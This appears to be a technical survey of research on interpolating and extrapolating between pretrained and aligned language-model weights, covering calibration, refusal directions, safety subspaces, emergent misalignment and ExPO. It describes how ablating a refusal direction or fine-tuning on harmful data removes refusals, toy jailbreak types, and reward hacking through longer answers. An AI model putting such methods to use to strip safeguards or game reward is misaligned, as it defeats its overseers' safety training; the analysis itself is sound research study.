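In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) came closest to studying the line from θ0 to θ1. They used pretrained models as θ0 and the developers' instruction-tuned versions as θ1, so Δθ covers everything the developers did after pretraining. They tested Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, at values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Their main results follow an arc between the two checkpoints, but straight-line interpolation gave nearly identical figures.

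They were mainly interested in calibration. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident in a set of answers gets 90% of them right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Instruction tuning greatly increased this error in all seven Gemma and Qwen models in their main comparison. On one set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

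For Gemma-3-12B, they also went past the aligned checkpoint, up to λ = 2. The straight-line results include MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark:

| λ | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | MATH, hardest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 44.0 | 0.13 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
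| 0.4 | 44.2 | 0.22 | 41.4 | 39.1 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.31 | 49.2 | 47.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.2 | 0.40 | 67.7 | 51.9 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 0.55 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.2 | 36.7 | 0.57 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 0.61 | 58.8 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.67 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0.4, the model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the pretrained or the aligned checkpoint, and its calibration error was less than half that of the aligned one. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model peaked at 51.6% at λ = 0.5, compared with 49.4% for the pretrained model and 47.8% for the aligned one. Choosing the best λ after seeing the test results slightly overstates the benefit of interpolation, but the gain doesn't depend on that choice, because the midpoint beat both checkpoints for both models.

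The improvement was in knowledge questions, but at λ = 0.4 the 12-billion-weight model had lost almost half its score on following instructions and 17 points on mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning leaves the model in a narrow region of low loss and that interpolation moves it towards a broader one. They have no formal theory of why the intermediate models do better than those at both ends.

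Image classifiers show a smaller effect of this kind. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) moved trained networks a tenth of the way towards matched partners, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain. But the classifiers' peaks lie close to the ends of the line, while Gemma's lie near the middle, so the cause may be different.

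### From interpolation to extrapolation

It is tempting to conclude that if the line works between the checkpoints, it should also work a little way past the second one. But a barrier depends only on the loss at λ between 0 and 1. Consider this loss:

L(λ) = 2 for λ ≤ 1

L(λ) = 2 + 1000(λ − 1)³ for λ > 1

The loss is flat between the checkpoints, which is the best connectivity possible, and the perplexity there is 7.4. The loss rises to 3 at λ = 1.1 (perplexity 20) and to 10 at λ = 1.2 (perplexity about 22,000). The slope and second derivative are both zero at λ = 1, so there is no corner to mark where the rise begins. Measurements at or below λ = 1, however precise, could not distinguish this model from one whose loss stays flat up to λ = 5.

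Extrapolation needs further assumptions. Let s(λ) be a score that should go up, such as the share of harmful requests refused, and let a be its slope at λ = 1. If the second derivative of s never exceeds M in size between 1 and 1 + δ, then

s(1 + δ) ≥ s(1) + aδ − Mδ²/2

A small step past the aligned checkpoint is therefore sure to help if the slope is positive, but a large step is sure to help only if the curvature is also small. With a slope of 10 points per unit of λ and a curvature bound of M = 50, going to λ = 1.2 gains at least one point, and from λ = 1.4 onward no gain is guaranteed. The slope can be estimated by comparing λ = 0.9 with λ = 1, but checking the curvature requires testing models past λ = 1.

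A positive slope is not guaranteed either. If training has fully minimised its loss, the slope of that loss at θ1 is zero in every direction. Going further can improve the score only if training stopped early or the score measures something other than the training loss.

Gemma-3-12B failed both conditions, on different tests. Its MMLU-Pro score was already falling before λ = 1 and kept falling afterwards. Its IFEval score rose by 2.0 points between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so the slope looked favourable, but it fell by 1.7 points between λ = 1 and λ = 1.1. At λ = 2, the model scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro and solved almost none of the mathematics problems.

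Rofin and colleagues had more success extrapolating GPT-2 Large past their positive-review model. The text became even more positive, and perplexity and grammar remained stable for some distance. They fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps at a very low learning rate, so Δθ was probably small. For a given curvature of the loss in weight space, M grows with the square of Δθ's length, so a small Δθ leaves more room to extrapolate.

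### Low loss and changing safety

Good connectivity is also weak evidence about safety between the checkpoints. If the starting checkpoint answers harmful requests that the aligned one refuses, safety behaviour must change somewhere on the line between them. When the loss barrier is low, this change can happen without a noticeable rise in loss.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests with little change in its average loss, because such requests are a tiny part of the text being averaged. Suppose they make up one in a thousand test examples of equal length, and a model that stops refusing has a loss 5 higher on those examples. The average loss rises by 0.005 and perplexity by half a percent. The barrier of 0.18 for Pythia-160M, which Li and Shen describe as near zero, is 36 times as large as that rise in loss. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, so a barrier measured on it may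 not show that a model has stopped refusing entirely.

Hu and colleagues measured safety between the checkpoints using ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark on which higher scores are safer. Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 at λ = 1 but 58.2 at λ = 0.9, even though its MMLU-Pro accuracy was higher at 0.9 and its mathematics score was unchanged. Over the same interval, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its pretrained version's score of 60.3. Hu and colleagues argue that mixing an aligned model with its public pretrained version can't produce anything less safe than the pretrained version. Interpolation doesn't guarantee this, and Qwen's scores don't support it, although the difference is small enough to be noise.

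These drops may exaggerate how abruptly safety changes. Some of the Qwen models show equally sudden jumps on tests unrelated to safety. The 1.5-billion-weight version's mathematics score stayed between 9% and 11% up to λ = 0.9, then reached 22% at λ = 1. Prompting the interpolated and released models differently could produce such jumps. Testing more values of λ between 0.9 and 1, with identical prompts, would show whether the safety drops are real.

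## Is there a safety direction in the weights?

Safety can change along the line from θ0 to θ1 while the average loss stays low. One possible explanation is that the weight difference, Δθ, mainly changes how the model responds to harmful requests. If so, Δθ could be called a "safety direction", and scaling it up should strengthen refusals with little effect on other behaviour.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested this idea on tiny transformers with about three million weights. They trained these models on an artificial language, which let them decide exactly which inputs counted as unsafe. They then repeated some of the measurements on Llama models.

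### An artificial language with unsafe inputs

Each input consists of two task symbols followed by 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for a rule that replaces every text symbol with another one, and the correct answer is the result of applying the two rules in turn. The text comes from a probabilistic grammar, which generates sequences through a branching series of random choices.

In ordinary language, a request is often unsafe only because of how its task and subject combine. Designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Jain and colleagues imitated this by splitting the grammar's branches into two groups. Eight of the ten tasks are safe for text from one group, but only two are safe for text from the other.

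The networks first learned to follow every kind of instruction. Safety training then taught them to respond to unsafe inputs with a "null" symbol, the equivalent of a refusal, and to keep answering safe ones. Jain and colleagues compared three training methods: SFT on the desired answers, DPO, and unlearning, which also teaches the desired answers but lowers the probability of the unsafe ones. Since the starting checkpoint was taken after instruction training, the difference between its weights and the final weights comes from safety training alone.

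### What the update responds to and what it adds

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and each layer turns one list of activations into another. If safety training changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's response to an incoming list of activations a changes by

ΔW a = σ1(v1 · a)u1 + σ2(v2 · a)u2 + …

This is the singular value decomposition again, where σ1, σ2 and so on are the strengths of the components. Each v is an input direction, and v · a measures how much of that direction the input a contains. Each u is an output direction in which the update adds its response.

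In the small networks, unsafe inputs had large components along the strongest input directions, while safe inputs had components close to zero. The update therefore changed how the networks processed unsafe inputs much more than how they processed safe ones.

The output directions were mostly ones that the original weights had hardly used. Suppose a layer turns both a safe and an unsafe request into (3, 0), because its weights always produce 0 in the second position. If an update adds 2 in the second position only for the unsafe request, the safe request stays at (3, 0) and the unsafe one becomes (3, 2). Later layers can then use the second number to tell the two apart.

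Activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. In the DPO network, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

The result about unused output directions needs a baseline, because these layers expand 192 numbers into 768. Whatever their weights are, they cannot produce outputs in at least 576 of the 768 directions, so even a random update would put about three quarters of its squared length there. Jain and colleagues had a suitable baseline in a network they fine-tuned further on ordinary instructions, whose update stayed much closer to the directions already in use.

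The evidence from Llama is weaker. Llama-2-7B-chat separated safe from unsafe requests into clusters, while the pretrained Llama-2-7B did not. The weight difference between the two models lay largely outside the directions that the pretrained weights used, but Jain and colleagues report no baseline for this result. The difference also mixes instruction following with safety, because it is measured from the pretrained model.

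### Scaling the update, and the jailbreaks it barely affects

If the update acts mainly on unsafe inputs, scaling it should mainly affect those inputs. Jain and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1.5 and found that the clusters moved steadily apart, both in Llama-2-7B and in the small networks. They also tested the small networks on jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a safety-trained model to do what it should refuse. Above λ = 1, the SFT network became more robust to jailbreaks and lost very little performance on safe inputs. It also became more robust when they added the weight difference from unlearning to its weights.

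The DPO and unlearning networks did not improve in this way above λ = 1. For Llama-2, Jain and colleagues measured only activations along the line, so their results don't show that scaling the update makes a chat model refuse more.

They used three kinds of jailbreak. One combines a safe task with an unsafe task. Another mixes text from the two groups of branches. The last uses a task symbol that never appeared in safety training, although it stands for the same rule as one that did, much like a harmful request in a language missing from the safety data. The table gives the accuracy with which each network followed the instruction at λ = 1, so lower is safer:

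| Training method | Ordinary unsafe input | Safe and unsafe task | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

These percentages are more useful for comparing jailbreaks than for estimating attack success rates. On ordinary unsafe inputs, the SFT network scored 51.6% for following the instruction but also 99.8% for giving the null symbol. These add up to more than 100%, so they can hardly describe the same outputs.

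The successful jailbreaks had activations similar to those of safe inputs, with only small components along the update's input directions. The update therefore barely affected them, even though their content was unsafe. Scaling cannot fully solve this problem because multiplying a response of zero by λ still gives zero.

Suppose a network refuses when the update's response is above 0.5, and that at λ = 1 the response is 1 for an ordinary unsafe request, 0.1 for a jailbreak and 0.05 for a safe request. The network starts refusing the jailbreak only when λ passes 5, and at λ = 10 it starts refusing the safe request too. If the jailbreak's response were 0.06, only values of λ between 8.3 and 10 would block it without causing over-refusal. These values are all far above 1.5, and Gemma-3-12B had already lost most of its abilities at λ = 2.

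This doesn't explain why scaling helped the SFT network, which had the weakest defences, and not the other two. Perhaps the SFT update pointed in a useful direction but had not gone far enough, so some jailbreaks were already close to the threshold.

### Other kinds of training use the same directions

Some methods for preserving a model's safety behaviour during later fine-tuning treat the strongest components of its alignment update as a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that hold this behaviour. They keep new weight updates out of this subspace or use it to repair the model afterwards. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a subspace is specific to safety.

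They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they took the difference between the pretrained model and the developer's aligned version, and used the strongest output directions of that difference as the candidate subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the subspace. As a control, they did the same with a subspace of equal size from a random matrix.

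The subspace contained the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematics update, though it should contain more of the harmful update if it were specific to safety. It also contained no more than the random subspace did, but the part inside it had more effect on behaviour. The results below are for subspaces with half of the available directions. Harmfulness is GPT-4o mini's average rating of responses to harmful requests, from 1 to 5, and the mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

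| Model | Harm: aligned model | Full harmful update | Candidate half | Random half | Maths: aligned model | Full maths update | Candidate half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 13% | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 47% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 61% | 72% | 65% | 64% |
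| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 74% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally, and are simply directions in which a model is easy to change. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Averaged over the five models, choosing the candidate half over the random half recovers an extra 24% of the full rise in harmfulness, but only an extra 12% of the full gain in mathematics. Rounding alone could move the mathematics figure by several points, so the gap may not be real. Still, "equally" is too strong, and the subspace may have some extra connection with safety, even though it isn't exclusive to safety.

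In a more practical test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics data mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell. Removing a random subspace reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered accuracy less, so removing the candidate subspace would be a poor way to clean up a contaminated model.

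Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the strongest output directions of different updates. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if a dedicated safety subspace existed, it should appear in both. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the largest in any layer of any model. When they replaced the developer's alignment with their own safety tuning, the largest overlap was between safety tuning and fine-tuning on mathematics. The findings also held for safety tuning with DPO.

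### Whether the two studies disagree

These results conflict less with Jain and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two studies mostly examine different sides of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues compare output directions, the u's in the formula above, while Jain and colleagues' claim that the update acts mainly on unsafe inputs depends on the input directions, the v's. Two updates can share an output direction and still respond to different inputs. If a safety update is u1v1ᵀ and a mathematics update is u1v2ᵀ, projecting onto u1 keeps all of both, even if v1 responds only to harmful requests and v2 only to equations.

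The updates also start from different kinds of model. Jain and colleagues' small networks could already follow instructions before safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues start from pretrained models, so their safety tuning has to teach the model to answer questions as well as to be safe. We should therefore expect some overlap with mathematics training.

The studies conflict over how far safety can be separated from general ability in practice. A small network with one refusal symbol and a fixed rule for what is unsafe may separate the two much more cleanly than a language model can. One reason, given in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), is that a model must understand that a request is harmful before it can refuse, and this understanding is part of its general ability. Measuring the input directions of a large model's safety update, with an instruction-tuned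 model as θ0, would help settle the disagreement.

### Directions in activations

Much of the discussion of a "safety direction" is about activations rather than weights. At each layer, Qwen2.5-14B represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and a direction in activations is a pattern across those numbers. A direction in its weights is a pattern across about 14 billion numbers. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

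In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, with little effect on their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

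Adding a direction to the activations in this way shifts them by the same amount for every input, so over-refusal is unsurprising. With a weight change, the size of the shift depends on the input through v · a, which is how Jain and colleagues could scale up a safety update without making their SFT network refuse safe inputs.

Removing a single direction did not always eliminate refusal. After its removal, the three Llama-2 models had attack success rates of 61% to 80% without the developer's safety instructions in the prompt, but only 4% to 23% with them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several refusal directions within a single model, which they describe as "concept cones". A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basic directions, and each of these should affect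 refusal. Every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although the effect on refusal became less reliable as they added dimensions.

The basis directions of a cone can affect one another even though they are at right angles. Removing one in an early layer can weaken another in later layers, because the network's nonlinear steps mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be removed while leaving the others' strength almost unchanged, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four of these together had a larger effect than removing Arditi and colleagues' single direction, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

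*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why one direction can look sufficient. It reports a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the direction for harmful requests had a more selective effect, as the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

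Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in activations either. In their main test, the strongest activation directions for harmful prompts overlapped heavily with those for mathematics prompts, sometimes more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other. This result is compatible with a refusal direction, because two groups of prompts can vary along the same hundred directions and still have different averages along one of them, which is enough to tell the groups apart.

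### Why an activation direction need not be a weight direction

Blocking a harmful direction in the activations may not have the same effect as blocking it in the weight updates. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the two in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one topic starts to behave badly on others. Before any of this training, Nadaf measured how the model's activations differed when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. A small set of directions captured most of this difference across four unrelated topics.

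Normal fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on a broad set of questions. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% with random directions removed instead. Nadaf then left the activations unchanged and removed the persona directions from the weight gradients, so the trained matrices could not change along them. The rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for unrestricted training of the same matrices.

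Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, provide a decomposition that shows how this can happen. Leaving out the nonlinearity, a layer with original weights W0 and original input h0 changes its output during fine-tuning by

W0Δh + ΔW h0 + ΔWΔh

Restricting ΔW affects only the last two terms. The first term depends on Δh, the change in the layer's input, which comes from changes in earlier layers. Suppose a layer's original weights add 2 units along the persona direction for each unit of some incoming feature. If training changes an earlier layer so that this feature rises from 0 to 3, the persona component rises from 0 to 6 without any change to the later layer's weights. The earlier layer's change can lie entirely outside the persona directions.

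Nadaf's two experiments are not exactly parallel, because the activation experiment trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient experiment trained only two. Removing the persona directions from the activations also eliminated the bad advice on the original topic, so it may have prevented the model from playing a bad character at all. When Nadaf allowed only weight changes along the persona directions, the misalignment rate reached 11.5%, so these changes can cause some misalignment, but unrestricted training evidently didn't depend on them.

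Editing the weights afterwards was no more successful. When Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models, broad misalignment did not decrease, perhaps because this component made up only 0.3% of each change.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes pairs of LoRA updates to Qwen2.5-7B in eight subject areas, one trained on the subject alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that makes the first update safe. These corrections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 between subjects, even though safety training affected the activations in similar ways. The paper concludes that no fixed direction in the weights can make an arbitrary update safe. But cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour, as the RELEX results showed. Applying one subject's correction to another subject's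 update would give more direct evidence.

### What "a safety direction" can mean

The evidence from language models is mostly against the strongest claim, that some directions in the weights serve safety and nothing else. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also describes the recent literature as showing that safety is spread over many directions and overlaps with general ability. Jain and colleagues' small networks come closest to an exception, but even there the separation is in which inputs the update affects.

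A weaker claim is that a single weight direction would make any fine-tuned version of a model safe. The low similarity between corrections for different subjects also counts against this claim, but less decisively. The evidence is much better for activation directions that control refusal. However, a model can have several of these, and none has to match the weight difference from alignment training.

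The evidence best supports the modest claim that, starting from a particular checkpoint, moving the weights along Δθ changes safety. How much else changes depends on what the training that produced Δθ covered. In the small networks, it covered only safety, and safe inputs were almost unaffected. In Gemma-3-12B, it covered everything after pretraining, so Δθ also improved instruction following and mathematics. Scaling Δθ amplifies all of these changes but does little about harmful requests that the original update failed to affect.

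## Extrapolating past the aligned checkpoint to raise preference scores

If scaling up Δθ amplifies the effects of training, a model trained to give answers people prefer should give answers they like even more when λ exceeds 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* with their model extrapolation method, ExPO. The paper was originally titled *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and was published under its current title in 2025. In ExPO, θ0 is an SFT model, θ1 is the same model after preference training, and λ = 1 + α.

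### The first-order argument

Let s(λ) be a score for how well the model at λ matches human preferences. Nobody can write this score down exactly, but a reward model's average rating can stand in for it. If Δθ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting checkpoint gives

s(λ) ≈ s(0) + λs′(0)

where s′(0) is the slope of the score along Δθ at θ0. Setting λ = 1 shows that this slope is about s(1) − s(0), which is positive if preference training worked at all. Putting it back into the formula with λ = 1 + α gives

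s(1 + α) ≈ s(1) + α[s(1) − s(0)]

If training raised the score by 2 points, α = 0.3 should add another 0.6.

The argument assumes that Δθ is small, which is often true for preference training. In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model based on Mistral-7B, the average change per weight was about 30 times smaller in DPO than in the SFT before it. Zheng and colleagues also scored interpolated versions of several open models and found that the score rose as λ went from 0 to 1, as the formula predicts. As with linear mode connectivity, though, good results between the checkpoints don't guarantee good results beyond them.

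### The second-order term

The first-order formula has no upper limit, since doubling α always doubles the gain. Expanding around the aligned checkpoint and keeping one more term gives

s(1 + α) ≈ s(1) + aα + ½cα²

where a is the slope at λ = 1 and c is the curvature, both measured along Δθ. If a is positive and c is negative, the score peaks at α = −a/c. The gain there is a²/(−2c), and it has vanished by the time α is twice as large.

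With a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of −1, the gain is 0.4α − 0.5α². The best extra step is α = 0.4, which gains 0.08. At α = 0.8 the gain is zero, though the slope alone would predict 0.32, and at α = 1 the model scores 0.1 below the aligned checkpoint. In terms of λ, the peak is at 1.4 and overshoot begins at 1.8. The curve is flat near its peak, with a gain of 0.075 at both α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, so a coarse search is good enough.

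### Why training has to stop short

ExPO works only if a is positive, which requires training to have stopped short of the best possible score. The simplest reason for stopping short is too few training steps.

The KL penalty is another reason extrapolation can raise preference scores. Training that maximises reward minus the penalty stops where a further step would add as much penalty as reward. Suppose the reward and the penalty both rise with a slope of 0.4 at θ1. The training objective is then flat, but the score on a benchmark that ignores the penalty is still rising. ExPO moves past θ1 and gains reward that the penalty had kept training from reaching.

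Extrapolation makes the reward model's scores less reliable because it moves the model further from θ0, so a score at λ = 1.5 deserves less trust than the same score at λ = 1. For small weight changes, the KL term grows with roughly the square of the distance from θ0, so it is about 2.25 times as large at λ = 1.5 as at λ = 1.

In the Zephyr experiments, the main reason is probably too little training. The DPO run used a weak penalty (β = 0.01) and lasted only 478 steps at a low learning rate.

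### Partly trained models

Zheng and colleagues tested the premise directly by repeating Zephyr's DPO training and stopping some runs early. The full run makes one pass through about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. For each model, they tried several values of α and kept the one with which the model's answers to 1,000 separate prompts got the highest average score from a reward model.

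They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions typical of real users. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the model's answer and one from GPT-4. The win rate is the average probability that it chooses the model's answer. GPT-4 Turbo tends to choose longer answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for this.

| Share of training | Chosen λ | Win rate, λ = 1 | Win rate, chosen λ | Length-controlled, λ = 1 | Length-controlled, chosen λ |
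|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 4.7% | – | 8.7% | – |
| 10% | 9 | 5.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolation raised the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the fully trained model's 17.3%. Training this model and searching for α took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run. The 1,000 prompts used in the search do not explain the gain. Training the 20% model on those prompts and their preference labels raised its reward score by only 0.09, while extrapolation raised it by 1.71.

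These runs also make it possible to compare the first-order and second-order formulas with real gains. If the score follows a parabola that peaks at the chosen α, the gain at the peak is

α²/(1 + 2α) × [s(1) − s(0)]

The SFT model's reward score on the 1,000 prompts was 2.97. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the published scores, including those from a run on 5% of the data.

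| Share of training | Score at λ = 1 | Chosen α | First-order gain | Second-order gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 25 | 4.00 | 1.96 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 8 | 4.96 | 2.33 | 2.23 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 2.5 | 3.50 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first-order formula overstates the gain at least twofold in every run, while the second-order formula is never off by more than about 0.3. However, the second-order formula can't be used to choose where to stop, because the calculation uses the best α, which was known only after the search.

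Past the peak, the parabola overestimates the gain. For the model trained on 40% of the data, it predicts some gain until α = 1, but the best value tried was α = 0.5, and at α = 0.6 the model already scored worse than with no extrapolation. The 20% model did best at α = 2.5 and was below its starting score by α = 4, although the parabola predicts a gain until α = 5. When α was much too large, the models produced gibberish or failed to end their answers. The best setting can evidently lie very close to a steep drop in score, and nothing in ExPO indicates when it does.

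### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues next applied ExPO to twelve finished open models from other developers, with 1.8 billion to 70 billion weights. Five had gone through ordinary DPO, two through repeated rounds of DPO and five through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and used the same separate reward model to choose among them.

| Model | Chosen λ | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
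|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 1.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 1.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 1.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 1.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 |
| Snorkel-7B | 1.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO | 1.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 1.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 |
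| Starling-7B-beta | 1.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 |

All twelve models improved on both measures. The largest gains were 10.1 points in win rate, for InternLM2-20B, and 4.5 points in length-controlled win rate, for Tulu-2-70B. The models also improved by up to 0.37 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. Some of these gains are small enough to be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to raise all twelve models' scores.

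Win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points, but by only 2.1 points after correcting for length, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. For seven of the twelve models, the best α found in the search was 0.5, the largest value allowed. Their best λ may therefore be above 1.5, and ExPO may be able to improve them more than the table shows.

ExPO also worked with other training methods. Across seven alternatives to standard DPO, it raised the reward scores of 13 out of 14 models, by 0.02 to 0.71. These scores come from the same prompts used to search for α, so the smallest gains mean little.

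Other abilities changed too. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose for all twelve models, by up to 4.7 points. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell for six models, with the largest drop in the Llama-3 model, from 67.3% to 59.6%. The two Zephyr models roughly doubled their GSM8K scores, from 14.0% to 28.3% and from 11.4% to 27.3%. Such a large gain without training suggests that they could already do much of the arithmetic and had been scoring poorly for another reason, perhaps the format of their answers.

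Zheng and colleagues report that ExPO usually amplified the side effects of alignment training. In the partly trained Zephyr models, DPO had raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered GSM8K scores, and extrapolation increased both changes.

### Longer answers

One of the amplified changes was in answer length. With the chosen λ, the 20% model's average answer grew from 294 to 567 tokens, and the 10% and 40% models' answers also became much longer. UltraFeedback has a slight bias towards longer answers, with preferred answers averaging 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the final judge's preference for long answers, but the search for α has no similar correction.

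Zheng and colleagues suspected that a model picks up more of this bias the longer it trains, which would explain why the 20% model ended up ahead of the fully trained one after extrapolation. To test this, they sorted the training data so that the pairs with the largest difference in length came first. After 20% of the steps, the model's answers averaged 748 tokens and its reward score was 5.05, higher than the 4.37 it reached on randomly ordered data. But extrapolation then raised the score only to 5.11, compared with 6.08 for the model trained on randomly ordered data, and added 127 tokens to the average answer. After 40% of the steps on sorted data, no value of α helped.

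Harder training on the same 20% of the data had a similar effect:

| Training | Reward, λ = 1 | Length, λ = 1 | Chosen λ | Reward, chosen λ | Length, chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.37 | 294 | 3.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Two passes | 4.93 | 338 | 1.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | 323 | – | no gain | – |
| Learning rate × 2 | 5.20 | 374 | 1.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 5.33 | 365 | 1.4 | 5.52 | 434 |

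Each change improved the model at λ = 1 but lowered the peak it reached through extrapolation. When Zheng and colleagues doubled the learning rate, for example, extrapolation made answers a third longer for a gain of 0.34. The peaks were lower partly because harder training leaves ExPO less room to improve the model beyond θ1. But room alone can't explain why the default run reached the highest peak. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of Δθ, which must point towards better answers, not towards reward hacking through longer ones.

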